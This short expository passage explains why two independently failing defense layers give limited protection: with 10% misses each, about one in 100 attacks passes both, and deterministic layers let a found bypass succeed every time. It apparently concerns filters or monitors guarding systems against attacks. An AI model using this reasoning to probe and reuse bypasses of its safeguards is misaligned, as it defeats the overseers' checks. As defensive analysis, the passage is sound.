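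Even two defense layers that fail independently give limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each layer misses 10% of the attacks from some source, 1% get past both. The attacker then needs about 100 different attacks on average to find one that does. If both layers always give the same result for the same wording, that attack will get past them every time.
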